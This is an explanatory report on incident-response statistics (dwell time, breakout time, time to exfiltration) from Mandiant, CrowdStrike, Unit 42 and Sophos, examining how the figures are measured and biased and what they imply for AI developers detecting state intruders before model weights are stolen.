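# Dwell time, breakout time and detection latency: what incident response figures show about catching state intruders before model weights are stolen

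## What do dwell time, breakout time and detection latency measure?

Dwell time is how long an intruder in a computer network goes unnoticed. Breakout time is how long the intruder takes to get from the first machine they enter to a second one, and time to exfiltration is how long they take to copy data out of the network. The best-known figures come from four security companies that investigate break-ins for their customers: Mandiant (owned by Google), CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks (whose investigators work under the name Unit 42) and Sophos. Each publishes a report about once a year, and security teams use the figures to judge how fast their own defences have to be.

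These figures also matter to AI companies, which need to detect intruders before they steal model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A developer that discovers a theft afterwards can fix the weakness the thief used, but it cannot get the copy back. Promises to delete stolen data are unreliable. In some of the extortion cases behind Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025), thieves supplied "proof" of deletion but had kept some of the files.

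### One intrusion from entry to removal

Suppose an intruder buys the password of an employee at an engineering company and logs in remotely on a Monday morning (initial access). On that first machine they find an administrator's credentials, and forty minutes later they use them to connect to a file server (lateral movement). They spend the next three days working out where the company keeps its designs. On Thursday night they send a compressed archive of the designs to a cloud storage account (exfiltration). Nobody notices until the following Wednesday, when monitoring software on the file server raises an alert and an analyst recognises what it means. By Friday an outside team has shut the intruder out.

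| When | What happens | Which measure starts or stops |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Initial access | Dwell time, breakout time and time to exfiltration all start |
| Monday 09:40 | First lateral movement | Breakout time stops at 40 minutes |
| Thursday 15:00 | The intruder finds the designs | None |
| Thursday 21:00 | Exfiltration | Time to exfiltration stops at 3 days 12 hours |
| Next Wednesday 09:00 | Detection | Dwell time stops at 9 days |
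| Next Friday 17:00 | Removal | None |

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) defines dwell time as the number of days an attacker is present in a compromised environment before anyone detects them. In practice, the count starts at the earliest evidence of compromise that investigators can find, which may be later than the actual entry. Unit 42 defines dwell time in almost the same words. Sophos (2025), in a press release that The Iskandarian reprinted, counted from the start of an attack to its detection.

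CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) defines breakout time, the company's own measure, as "the period between initial access and lateral movement onto another system". During that period the intruder looks around the network, steals credentials and gains higher privileges, so CrowdStrike treats breakout time as a test of the intruder's hands-on skill.

The starting point for breakout time has shifted a little. CrowdStrike's *2019 Global Threat Report Shows It Takes Innovation and Speed to Win* (2019) measured it from when an adversary first compromised an endpoint, meaning an ordinary computer or server. The older and newer wordings agree if the intruder comes in through an employee's laptop, but differ if the way in is an edge device, such as a firewall or VPN gateway at the border of the network. Read literally, the newer wording defines the move from the firewall to the first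 server as the breakout, while under the older wording, measurement only starts with that move.

Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) defines time to exfiltration as "the duration between initial compromise and confirmed data theft". "Confirmed" must mean that investigators could establish that a theft took place. The period can't run until the day they established it, because the figure is sometimes only minutes. The definition leaves open whether the period ends when the first byte leaves or the last. The difference is trivial for a folder of documents but may not be for files as large as model weights.

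Some firms also time other steps. Sophos measures how soon attackers make their first attempt on Active Directory, the system that controls accounts and permissions in most Windows networks. Mandiant measures the "time to hand-off", from when one criminal group gets in until a second group has access.

Each of these measures can be calculated only for intrusions that reach its end point. If defenders catch an intruder on the first machine, there is no breakout time to record, and an intrusion that nobody discovers has no dwell time. When CrowdStrike ranked attacker groups by speed in *First-Ever Adversary Ranking in 2019 Global Threat Report* (2019), it could use only intrusions in which it had seen lateral movement and knew who was responsible.

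### Detection latency

Detection latency is the time from any given action by the intruder to its detection. The engineering company's latency was nine days for the initial login, forty minutes less for the lateral movement, and five and a half days for the exfiltration. Dwell time is the latency for the initial login. To keep its designs, the company needed to detect a step earlier than the exfiltration before 21:00 on Thursday, so a dwell time of three days would have been short enough to prevent the theft, but four days would have been too long.

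For a single intrusion, subtracting the time to exfiltration from the dwell time shows whether detection came too late and by how much. The same subtraction doesn't work with published figures. In Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026), the median dwell time is three days (72 hours), and exfiltration comes about 79 hours after the start of the attack, which would put detection seven hours before the theft. But when Sophos measured the interval directly, it found that detection came 1.87 hours after the theft. The two results can differ without either being wrong, because only intrusions with a theft have an exfiltration time, so the figures describe different sets of cases. Even within one set, the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the differences.

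After an intrusion is detected, somebody still has to read the alert, believe it and cut off the intruder's access. CrowdStrike's "1-10-60 rule" sets targets of one minute to detect an intrusion, ten minutes to investigate it and an hour to remediate or contain it. Organisations can take much longer. In one phishing case that Sophos handled, the victim delayed resetting its staff's credentials, and nearly a week later the attacker was still inside and sending a third wave of phishing emails from an employee's account. Dwell time does not include the period between detection and containment, when the intruder can continue copying data.

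### Who ends the dwell time

Mandiant sorts its cases by detection source, meaning who first found the compromise. Detection is internal when the victim finds it unaided, for instance through an alert from its own security software. The source is an external entity when an outsider, such as the police or another security company, finds it first and warns the victim. In the third category, the adversary announces the intrusion, typically in a ransom note. In 2025 adversaries were the source in 14% of Mandiant's investigations. The share was 44% among ransomware cases, in which attackers usually encrypt the victim's files and demand payment, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

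A short dwell time can therefore mean that the defenders were quick, or that the attacker had finished and was demanding payment. Suppose the intruder in the engineering company had encrypted the file server on Friday morning and left a ransom note. The dwell time would have been four days instead of nine, even though the company's defences would have detected nothing and the designs would have been stolen the night before. Mandiant's data show this pattern, with a median dwell time of seven days in cases where the attacker notified the victim and nine days in cases that victims found themselves. Sophos attributes its own low figure to both faster attackers and better defenders.

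Attackers' motives largely determine whether they reveal themselves. Criminals want money, and to extort it they have to tell the victim about the break-in. A state intruder is a group working for a government, usually to spy, and the reports classify most of these cases as espionage. Spies gain nothing by revealing a break-in and may want to keep their access for years. Mandiant's median dwell time in 2025 was 122 days for espionage, compared with 14 days across all its cases.

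Some state activity is also done for profit. North Korea places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities so that their salaries go to the government. Mandiant counts those cases separately, and their median was also 122 days. The distinction between espionage and crime still matters when someone uses one of these figures in an argument about spies. CrowdStrike's headline breakout time, for example, covers only "eCrime", its word for criminal intrusions.

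### Median, mean, quartile and record

The firms also summarise their cases in different ways. For example, seven invented intrusions might have dwell times of 1, 2, 4, 9, 14, 30 and 360 days.

The median is the middle value when the cases are put in order, here 9 days. The mean, or ordinary average, is the total divided by the number of cases, here 420 ÷ 7 = 60 days, which is longer than six of the seven intrusions lasted. Quartiles divide the ordered list into four parts. The first quartile here is 2 days and the third is 30, so roughly a quarter of the cases were over within 2 days and roughly a quarter lasted 30 days or more. The record is the shortest or longest single case, here 1 day or 360 days.

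If the longest intrusion lasted 720 days instead of 360, the median would stay at 9 but the mean would jump to 111. The usual reason for reporting dwell time as a median is that a single break-in that went unnoticed for years would dominate the mean. But the median shows almost nothing about how long the longest intrusions lasted, and those are likely to include the ones by patient spies.

CrowdStrike reports breakout time as a mean, which was 29 minutes for criminals in 2025, along with the fastest time recorded, 27 seconds. A few slow intruders can raise a mean, so the typical criminal may well have taken less than 29 minutes. CrowdStrike warned in 2019 that individual intrusions vary widely around its averages.

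Unit 42 offers the clearest example of how much the choice of summary matters, because it publishes several for the same data. In its 2026 report, the median time to exfiltration was two days, the first quartile was 72 minutes, and 22% of incidents took less than an hour. A quarter of incidents therefore took 72 minutes or less. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), the company's own online summary, describes 72 minutes as the time that attackers needed "in the fastest cases we investigated". That wording makes 72 minutes sound like the minimum, although more than a fifth of the incidents were faster. Treating 72 minutes as typical would be a larger error in the opposite direction, since the median is forty times as long.

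### What the publishers sell

The figures come from three kinds of product and service. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records activity on computers and servers and raises alerts, like the one that caught the intruder in the engineering company. Most edge devices cannot run it. Managed detection and response (MDR) is a service in which an outside firm watches a client's systems around the clock and acts on the alerts. Incident response (IR) is the work of investigating and removing an intruder once somebody suspects a compromise. Unit 42's published cases are incident response, since each client's own security team had already called for help.

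Mandiant sells incident response, simulated attacks and advice on hardening networks. CrowdStrike's main product is Falcon, a software platform that includes EDR, and it also sells threat hunting, in which its staff search clients' systems for intruders. Its breakout figures grew out of that business. According to CrowdStrike's *Why “Breakout Time” Is Critical to Your Security Strategy*, the first average came from 30 trillion security events that the company collected in 2017, so it was based more on monitoring data than on investigators' case files. Palo Alto Networks sells security platforms for networks and cloud systems, as well as Unit 42's services. Sophos sells both IR and MDR, and 69% of the cases in its 2026 report came from MDR customers.

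All four therefore benefit if readers conclude that attackers are fast and in-house defences are slow. CrowdStrike's 2019 article goes straight from the 1-10-60 rule to the advice that meeting it will require products such as Falcon. Unit 42's 2026 recommendations include keeping an incident response firm on retainer and consolidating network and cloud security on a single platform. These incentives don't make the numbers false, but they probably help explain why the publicity includes the 72-minute figure and omits the two-day one.

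Sophos has the most direct commercial stake in its comparison of MDR and IR cases. The median dwell time was two days for MDR cases and five for IR cases, which Sophos presents as evidence that continuous monitoring works. It may well be right, but companies that pay for monitoring probably differ in other ways from those that call for help after a break-in, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to the service. To its credit, Sophos publishes a redacted version of its case data on GitHub, where outsiders can examine it.

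## How does a firm get these numbers out of an investigation?

Investigators work out the start and end of a dwell time afterwards, from whatever records the victim still has. The detection date is usually easy to establish, but the start date is harder, and most errors in it make the intrusion look shorter than it was.

### From the client's call to a row in a dataset

Suppose a state intruder breaks into a shipping company on 3 January through a flaw in its VPN gateway, and nobody notices. On 1 June a government agency warns the company that one of its servers is communicating with an address that spies use, and the company calls an incident response firm that afternoon. The true dwell time is 149 days, but the investigators don't know that yet.

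Investigators begin by collecting evidence. On machines with EDR software, they can look up which programs ran and when. Firewalls, VPN gateways and cloud services keep logs of connections and logins. The investigators copy the disks and memory of any suspicious machine. Then they work backwards. The agency's warning leads them to one server, the server's login records lead to the account the intruder used, and the account's history leads to other machines. On each machine they look for an older trace of the intruder. When they can't find one, they record the date of the oldest trace, which Mandiant calls "the first evidence of malicious activity", as the start of the intrusion.

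Even with complete records, investigators have to judge when an intrusion began. Sophos points out that a criminal may have stolen a password long before anyone logs in with it. In the cases that Mandiant attributes to stolen credentials, the first evidence is typically the login, so the count starts there rather than at the theft. The starting point is also a matter of judgement when one criminal group takes over from another. In 30% of the ransomware cases where Mandiant could identify the way in, the attackers used a foothold that another group had already established. Mandiant excludes the first group's activity before the hand-off from its ransomware data, so the dwell times for these cases probably start when the second group arrived.

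Investigators also need a rule for deciding when an intrusion was detected. For the shipping company, the date is 1 June, the day of the warning. If its antivirus software had raised an alert in February that nobody read, that alert shouldn't count under Mandiant's definition, because the company hadn't discovered anything. An investigator who did count it would cut the dwell time by more than half.

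Somebody then turns the case into a row of data, with columns such as the victim's industry, the way in, the two dates and whether the intruder stole anything. Sophos uses 52 such fields. For its 2026 report, Sophos went back to the case's lead investigator when the data was unclear. It excluded any incident it still couldn't clarify, along with any that might expose a customer or harm its relationship with one. It then went through the timeline of each remaining case again to settle when the intruder got in, how long they stayed and when they took data.

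Sophos doesn't say how many cases it set aside. The ones it couldn't clarify probably include many with missing logs, and the logs from the start of an intrusion are more likely to be gone if the intrusion was long. If so, discarding unclear cases removes more long dwell times than short ones. The last step is to choose a statistic, usually the median.

### The start is the earliest evidence that survives

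If the shipping company keeps its logs for 90 days, on 1 June it has no logs from before 3 March. Investigators who depend on those logs can't record a dwell time of more than 90 days, even if the intruder was there for longer.

| Records available | Earliest date they cover | Longest dwell time investigators could record |
|---|---|---|
| Everything since before the break-in | 3 January | 149 days |
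| 90 days of logs, preserved on 1 June | 3 March | 90 days |
| 90 days of logs, preserved a week late, on 8 June | 10 March | 83 days |
| 7 days of logs, preserved on 1 June | 25 May | 7 days |
| 24 hours of logs, preserved on 1 June | 31 May | 1 day |

The recorded figure can be lower still, because the intruder may not have done anything visible on the first day the logs cover. If the oldest trace is a login on 20 March, the case enters the dataset with a dwell time of 73 days. Other evidence sometimes reveals the true date of the break-in. For example, a malicious file on the VPN gateway might still carry its creation date of 3 January, although intruders can falsify such dates.

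Short retention is common in practice. Missing logs were the second most frequent problem in a miscellaneous category of findings that Sophos tracks, behind the absence of multi-factor authentication. Usually the logs were simply unavailable, but cases in which the victim had not kept them long enough doubled in a year. Sophos attributes the rise largely to firewalls that keep only seven days of logs by default, and in some cases 24 hours. Its investigators often can't see all the logs for the machines involved, and sometimes can't see any. When Sophos charted the hour at which attacks began, it could establish a definite time for only 321 cases from January 2023 to October 2025, fewer than half the number it kept for the last of those years alone. (The chart covers the main types of attack and leaves out others, such as email fraud.)

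Missing firewall logs also affect time to exfiltration, because that figure counts only confirmed thefts. Sophos confirmed data theft in 49.8% of its ransomware cases and suspected it in about another 4%. In most of the suspected cases, missing firewall logs were part of the reason Sophos couldn't be sure. An AI developer with the same gap in its records might be unable to tell whether a very large file had left its network.

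Some intruders also destroy the evidence. Mandiant has seen espionage groups and North Korean IT workers remove traces of their activity and use the victim's own administrative tools to stay hidden. In one Unit 42 case, an Iranian group installed a custom backdoor and then tried to erase signs of its activity. Deleting or altering evidence made up the largest share of the evasion techniques Unit 42 recorded. Deletion therefore shortens the recorded dwell time most when the intruder had the strongest reason to hide.

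How much this distorts a median depends on where the median lies. Mandiant's overall median is 14 days, so recording a 149-day intrusion as 90 days doesn't change it, but recording the intrusion as seven days pulls the median down. The espionage median is 122 days, so even 90-day logs can move a case from above the median to below it. In half of those espionage cases, investigators found traces at least 122 days older than the detection, so the logs can't have been too short to show early activity in every case. But the true median for the same cases may well be longer.

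### Which cases each firm counts

The four firms draw on different kinds of customer and disclose different amounts about them.

| Firm | Period | Cases | Where the cases come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos | November 2024 to October 2025 | 661 | 69% MDR and 31% IR; 84% from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees |
| Unit 42 | October 2024 to September 2025 | More than 750 | IR clients, about 65% of them based in the US, with a tendency towards larger organisations |
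| Mandiant | January to December 2025 | Not stated; more than 500,000 hours of work | IR clients worldwide |
| CrowdStrike | January to December 2025 | Not stated | Criminal intrusions, mostly found by monitoring customers' systems |

Sophos is the most explicit about its methods, and its explanations show how easily a firm's own business can change the data. Its previous report (Sophos, 2025) used 413 cases, and the new one uses 661. Some of the growth probably came from buying another security company, Secureworks, in February 2025, since the new report includes that company's incident response cases. Sophos also began to sell investigations by the hour, so customers could afford to have a minor suspicion investigated. Cases of attempted email fraud then rose fourfold, and Sophos suspects that the new service is the reason. Customers who call early about small problems will tend to add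 short dwell times to the data, even if attackers behave as before.

The proportion of MDR customers matters in the same way. If most of the cases had come from IR customers instead, Sophos' overall median of three days would have been closer to the five days for IR cases.

Unit 42 acknowledges that its cases lean towards larger organisations with more mature security, so its clients probably resemble a big AI developer more than Sophos' do. It also "emphasized cases that reveal emerging trends". For some unspecified topics, this meant using only a small part of the data, so its figures are a less reliable guide to the typical intrusion than one would expect from 750 cases. Its offer to help customers with two vulnerabilities in Palo Alto Networks' own firewall software brought in a disproportionate number of cases involving them, and Unit 42 adjusted the data for this where it thought appropriate.

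Many of the 750 cases can't have a time to exfiltration. Among high-technology clients, only 29% of Unit 42's investigations were network intrusions. Another 12% were "exposure investigations", and the rest included email fraud, insider misconduct and a few jobs that involved only preserving evidence. The median time to exfiltration must come from the cases with a confirmed theft and a known start, and Unit 42 doesn't publish how many there were.

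### What CrowdStrike discloses about breakout time

Breakout times come from OverWatch, CrowdStrike's threat-hunting team. CrowdStrike's 2021 blog post *The Myth of Part-Time Threat Hunting, Part 1* has the clearest description of which intrusions count. The 2020 average for criminals covered hands-on intrusions, in which a person is operating inside the victim's systems, "where breakout time was able to be derived". This excludes intrusions that never got past the first machine, and any for which CrowdStrike couldn't establish both when the intruder got in and when they moved to a second machine.

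The start may often be hard to establish. According to the same post, hunters routinely see lateral movement coming from a machine that doesn't have CrowdStrike's monitoring software. If the intruder entered through that machine, CrowdStrike may see them reach the second one without knowing how long they had been on the first. It could drop the case, or it could measure from the earliest activity it can see, which would make the breakout look faster than it was. CrowdStrike doesn't say in the post which it does.

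CrowdStrike's publications give large counts of intrusions and alerts, but only some of these can have involved a breakout that the company was able to time. When CrowdStrike ranked attackers by speed in 2019, it cited more than 30,000 intrusions its teams had investigated the year before. In 2022, it reported 77,000 potential intrusions. Its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives 36,000 notifications and alerts to customers a year. CrowdStrike publishes the 29-minute average for 2025 without a case count, median or quartiles, so outsiders cannot calculate how much a few extreme cases affected it.

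CrowdStrike has also changed which intrusions it counts. Its threat hunting reports used to cover only hands-on intrusions, but the 2026 edition adds automated attacks. In that edition, CrowdStrike reports that intrusions grew by about 4%, compared with 27% the year before. THE Journal's *Cloud Crime on the Rise as Attackers Exploit Trust* (2026) warns that it would be inappropriate to plot growth over several years on a simple chart because of this change. The warning is about the number of intrusions, but if CrowdStrike also starts including automated attacks in breakout time, the average could fall simply because software moves faster than people.

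### How many cases are behind Mandiant's medians?

Mandiant bases its statistics on what it calls "targeted attack activity." It reports more than 500,000 hours of work in 2025 but doesn't give the number of cases, which the precision of a median depends on. The case numbers below are estimates inferred from its published, rounded percentages, and Mandiant has not confirmed them.

Mandiant reports that 48.1% of ransomware cases lasted a week or less, 29.6% lasted 8 to 30 days, 18.5% lasted 31 days to six months, and 3.7% lasted six months to a year. These percentages are 13/27, 8/27, 5/27 and 1/27, rounded, so the number of ransomware cases is probably 27 or a multiple of 27.

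The figures for all investigations show that there were more than 27 ransomware cases. Intrusions of five years or more made up 0.2% of the total. Even if there was only one, the total must be about 400 or more, because one case out of 300 would be 0.3%. Ransomware accounted for 13% of investigations, so there were at least 50 ransomware cases. The next multiple of 27 is 54, and with that many ransomware cases, a total of 412 investigations reproduces every percentage in the distribution.

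| Dwell time | All investigations | Inferred cases | Ransomware | Inferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 41.5% | 171 | 48.1% | 26 |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 83 | 29.6% | 16 |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 110 | 18.5% | 10 |
| 6 months to 1 year | 5.6% | 23 | 3.7% | 2 |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 24 | 0% | 0 |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% | 1 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | | 412 | | 54 |

Mandiant's breakdown of victims by industry supports the estimate, because its 17 percentages also convert into whole numbers of cases that add up to 412. Twice as many cases (824, including 108 of ransomware) would produce the same percentages, but only if every case count in all of these breakdowns were even, which is unlikely.

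Mandiant reports a median dwell time of nine days for its 54 ransomware cases, which is halfway between the 27th and 28th shortest. If the 54 were a random sample of all ransomware intrusions, the usual 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the 20th shortest to the 35th. The 20th lasted a week or less, and the 35th may have lasted two weeks or more, since it is the ninth of the 16 cases in the 8-to-30-day band. A change of a few days in this median from one year to the next could therefore easily be chance. Medians for smaller groups of cases are even less certain. Mandiant's eight-day median for ransomware intrusions discovered by an outside organisation appears to come from just eight cases.

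The overall median of 14 days is more precise. With 412 cases, the interval runs from the 187th shortest to the 226th, and both fall in the 8-to-30-day band. However, these intervals account only for chance. Mandiant's clients are not a random sample of victims, and having more of them wouldn't change that.

Readers can't tell from Mandiant's percentages how many cases lie behind the 122-day median for espionage, the median that matters most to an AI developer. Mandiant's investigators encountered 288 threat groups in 2025, and 16% of them, or about 46, were espionage groups. The number of cases may differ, because a group can appear in several investigations and an investigation can involve several groups. The median probably rests on a few dozen cases, so its margin of error is likely to be wide.

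Mandiant's percentages for how ransomware attackers got in fit a total of about 30 cases, which suggests that the firm could identify the way in for only about 30 of the 54. Yet all 54 seem to have a dwell time. Investigators can sometimes date a break-in without knowing how it happened, but in many of the other 24 or so cases, the earliest trace probably dated from after the break-in.

### Commercial interest and safeguards

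The firms choose which cases to compare as well as which figures to publicise, and the comparisons can mislead. CrowdStrike (2021) announced that average breakout time had fallen to 1 hour 32 minutes, "a threefold decrease from 2020". But that average covered only criminals, as the head of OverWatch explained in iTnews' *90 minutes after an intrusion, cybercriminals are laterally on the move*. The 2020 figure that fits the claim is 4 hours 37 minutes, almost exactly three times as long. CrowdStrike's blog post gives that as the average for all intrusions with a breakout, including those by states, and puts the 2020 average for criminals alone at well under two hours. So the threefold fall seems to come mostly from comparing two different groups of attackers, and the change among criminals was much smaller.

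CrowdStrike may have made that comparison by mistake, and its more recent series consistently covers only criminals. But the company still markets the figure prominently, putting the fall to 29 minutes in the subheading of the press release for its annual report (CrowdStrike, 2026).

A short dwell time helps Sophos sell monitoring, while a long one helps Mandiant sell investigations. So readers can't correct for commercial bias by assuming that every figure exaggerates the danger.

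Outsiders can check some of this work. Sophos introduced a public dataset for its 2024 cases, so anyone can recalculate a median or separate MDR from IR cases. They can't check whether an investigator dated an intrusion correctly, because the underlying logs are confidential. The dataset also omits the cases that Sophos set aside. Mandiant publishes no such dataset, but it has reported the distribution of its dwell times in the same bands for every year since 2018, so readers can see whether a change in the median reflects a shift across all its cases or only among those near the middle.

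## How long do intruders go unnoticed, and has detection improved?

In 2011, half of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated had gone unnoticed for 416 days or more. By 2025 the median was 14 days. Defenders probably deserve some of the credit that security companies tend to give them for this fall, but the kinds of intrusion that reach investigators have also changed. Adding short intrusions to a dataset lowers its median even if nobody gets better at detection.

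### The latest medians

| Cases | Median dwell time |
|---|---|
| Sophos, MDR | 2 days |
| Sophos, all | 3 days |
| Sophos, IR | 5 days |
| Sophos, IR without ransomware | 6 days |
| Mandiant, ransomware | 9 days |
| Mandiant, all | 14 days |
| Mandiant, victim warned by an outsider | 26 days |
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days |

The longest of these medians is about sixty times the shortest. Individual cases vary even more, with 41.5% of Mandiant's lasting a week or less and 11.6% lasting more than six months.

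Much of the variation in dwell time depends on who was monitoring the network. For Sophos' MDR customers, an analyst may investigate a strange login within hours. In 34% of Mandiant's cases, the victim first learned of the intrusion from another organisation.

The attackers differ too. The gap between Sophos' and Mandiant's figures remains when ransomware is left out. Sophos' median for non-ransomware IR cases is six days. Mandiant doesn't publish the equivalent median, but it must be between 8 and 30 days, because 40.5% of its non-ransomware cases lasted a week or less and 59.2% lasted 30 days or less. A more likely reason for the gap is that most of Sophos' cases come from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, which mainly attract criminals who want quick money, while Mandiant's clients attract more spies.

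Missing logs probably make some of the Sophos figures too low. *It takes two*, the Sophos report on 2024 (Shier, Gunn and Wood, 2025), found logs missing in 66% of IR cases and 39% of MDR cases. Attackers had wiped them in 17% of all cases. Because logs are missing more often in IR cases, the true gap between the two services may be wider than published.

### Mandiant's figures since 2011

Mandiant has by far the longest series. The table gives median dwell times in days, the share of victims that found the intrusion themselves, and the share of intrusions that lasted more than six months.

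| Year | All cases | Found by the victim | Reported from outside | Share found by the victim | Share over six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% | – |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% | – |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% | – |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% | – |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% | – |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% | – |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% | – |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% | 32.0% |
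| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% | 30.1% |
| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% | 20.8% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% | 18.8% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% | 18.0% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% | 11.6% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% | 13.4% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% | 11.6% |

The "reported from outside" column includes cases in which the attacker announced the intrusion, except, it seems, in 2025.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025) calls the rise in median dwell time from 10 to 11 days in 2024 the first increase since the report began in 2010. But Mandiant's own figures show that the median also rose in 2017, from 99 to 101 days. Both changes are too small to mean much.

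### The case for better detection

SiliconANGLE's *Google Mandiant report finds surprising fall in time to detect cyber intrusions* (2024) describes the fall in median dwell time to 10 days as a sign that organisations worldwide had become meaningfully better at spotting attackers. Three trends in the table seem to support this. Victims found 6% of intrusions themselves in 2011 and 52% in 2025. The median dwell time for intrusions they found themselves fell from 56 days in 2015 to nine in 2025. The share of intrusions lasting more than six months fell from 32% in 2018 to 11.6% in 2025.

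The growth in self-detection is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of it had happened by 2016. The share peaked at 62% in 2017, when median dwell time was still 101 days, and was 37% in 2022, when the median was 16 days. The jump from 6% to 37% between 2011 and 2012 probably reflects a change in Mandiant's clients, because organisations don't transform their defences in a year.

The nine-day median for intrusions that victims found themselves is more persuasive evidence that detection has improved. Mandiant counts intrusions revealed by a ransom note separately, so they don't lower this median. It fell by more than 80% between 2015 and 2025, while the share of victims that detected their own intrusions rose only from 47% to 52%.

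Even so, better defences may be only part of the reason. Noisy attackers are easier to catch, and Shier and colleagues note that ransomware has attracted many amateurs who are bad at staying quiet and covering their tracks. If an amateur sets off an antivirus alert on the third day, the case counts as internal detection with a short dwell time, although the same alert might never have caught a careful spy.

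Ransomware victims seem to have become better at noticing attacks. They found 41% of the ransomware intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 themselves, up from 30% in 2024, and the share attackers announced fell from 49% to 44%. But a change of this size could be due to chance, because there were only about 54 ransomware cases in 2025.

### The case for a different mix of cases

Ransom notes can lower the median dwell time without any improvement in detection. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, the median was five days when the attacker announced the intrusion and 12 days when the victim discovered it.

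Sophos' overall median dwell time fell from four days to two in 2024, which SecurityBrief UK attributes to the inclusion of managed detection and response (MDR) cases. Sophos' data had previously come only from incident response (IR) cases. Sophos gives a 2024 median of seven days for IR cases, and SC Media's *MDR vs IR* reports a median of one day for MDR cases. If Sophos had continued to count only IR cases, it might have announced a rise.

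Breaking the 2024 cases down further shows why monitoring makes such a difference.

| 2024 median dwell time | Ransomware | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| IR | 4 days | 11.5 days |
| MDR | 3 days | 1 day |

Shier and colleagues suggest that ransomware takes about as long in both groups because some of its steps, such as copying out large amounts of data, can't go much faster. Other intrusions have no natural end, so an intruder who logs in with a valid password and quietly takes files may stay until something goes visibly wrong, unless somebody is monitoring the network.

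The same breakdown also shows that detection and case mix are hard to separate. If an MDR team stops a ransomware gang before it encrypts anything, Sophos usually records the case as a network breach. This is probably one reason why ransomware made up 65% of its IR cases in 2024 but only 29% of its MDR cases. A fall in the ransomware share can therefore be a sign of better detection.

### How much of Mandiant's fall could ransomware explain?

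We can test the case-mix explanation by removing the extortion cases from the 2025 data and checking whether dwell time is still short. Mandiant's percentages imply about 412 cases, including 54 of ransomware. Another 10%, or about 41 cases, involved extortion over stolen data without encryption. Mandiant doesn't say how long those 41 lasted. The assumption least favourable to defenders is that they all ended within 30 days, because removing them then takes out as many short cases as possible.

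| | All cases | 30 days or less |
|---|---|---|
| All 2025 investigations | 412 | 254 |
| Minus ransomware | 54 | 42 |
| Minus other extortion | 41 | 41 at most |
| Remaining | 317 | 171 at least |

At least 171 of the remaining 317 cases, or 54%, lasted 30 days or less, so their median was at most 30 days. In 2018 the median for all cases, including any extortion cases Mandiant had that year, was 78 days. Extortion therefore can't explain the whole fall since 2018.

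The assumption is also too harsh. In August 2025, criminals using the CL0P name broke into companies through a flaw in Oracle's business software, but they didn't send their extortion emails until September. Some of these victims probably had intruders for over a month before they received a demand. Mandiant found the malware from this campaign in 3.2% of its investigations, more than any other kind.

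Attackers tried to make money in a minority of Mandiant's investigations from 2020 to 2025. The share stayed between 26% and 38%, while the median dwell time fell from 24 days to 14.

The fall before 2018 is harder to test because Mandiant's comparable distributions don't go back that far. The extreme assumption that every case in 2011 was espionage gives a rough limit on how much a changing mix of cases could explain. The 2025 median for espionage alone is 122 days, so a changing mix could account for the difference between 122 and 14 days, but not between 416 and 122. The rest would have to come from faster detection, less patient spies or poorer evidence of when they got in.

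### More short intrusions, not many fewer long ones

Percentages can hide changes in the number of long intrusions. If each of Mandiant's percentages represents a whole number of cases, they fit totals of 216 cases for 2019, 426 for 2024 and 410 for 2025. The regional figures support these estimates. For 2025 they fit 292 cases in the Americas, 67 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and 51 in Asia and the Pacific, which also add up to 410.

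| Dwell time | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week or less | 48 | 192 | 171 |
| 8 to 30 days | 40 | 75 | 83 |
| 31 days to 6 months | 63 | 102 | 110 |
| More than 6 months | 65 | 57 | 48 |
| Total | 216 | 426 | 412 |

If these estimates are right, Mandiant handled nearly twice as many cases in 2025 as in 2019, and most of the extra cases were short. Intrusions of 30 days or less rose from 88 to 254, while those lasting more than six months fell only from 65 to 48. Adding 17 long cases to the 2025 data, to match the 2019 number, would raise the median by only a few days. The extra short cases therefore account for almost all of the fall in the median from 56 days to 14.

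At most 83 of the 254 short cases in 2025 involved extortion. The other 171 or more are still almost twice the 2019 total for short cases of every kind. Some of the additional cases may be intrusions that would have lasted months in 2019 but that EDR now catches in the first week, which would be a real reduction in dwell time. Others may be small break-ins that companies would once have missed or handled themselves, but now refer to an outside firm because an alert worried them. These would lower the median without shortening any long intrusion. Mandiant's figures don't show how many of the additional cases are of each kind.

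If defenders have mainly become better at catching careless intruders in the first week, the median will keep falling, but a patient spy may be almost as hard to find as before. For an AI developer, the 48 intrusions that lasted more than six months are a better guide to that risk than the 14-day median. There were fewer of them than in 2019, even though the total has nearly doubled, which is modest evidence that defenders have also got better at stopping long intrusions.

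### Why did the median rise in 2025?

Mandiant says that long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers largely drove the rise in the median from 11 to 14 days, and there is some evidence for this. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups in its investigations, up from 8% in 2024. The cluster covering most of the North Korean IT workers was among those it encountered most often in the Americas. If espionage cases grew in line with the number of espionage groups, Mandiant would have had about 30 more of these long intrusions than the year before, roughly enough to raise the median by three days.

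But the number of long intrusions doesn't seem to have grown. By the estimates above, 159 cases lasted more than 30 days in 2024 and 158 in 2025, while the number lasting more than six months fell from 57 to 48. If spies and IT workers did account for more of the long cases, other kinds of long intrusion must have fallen by about as much.

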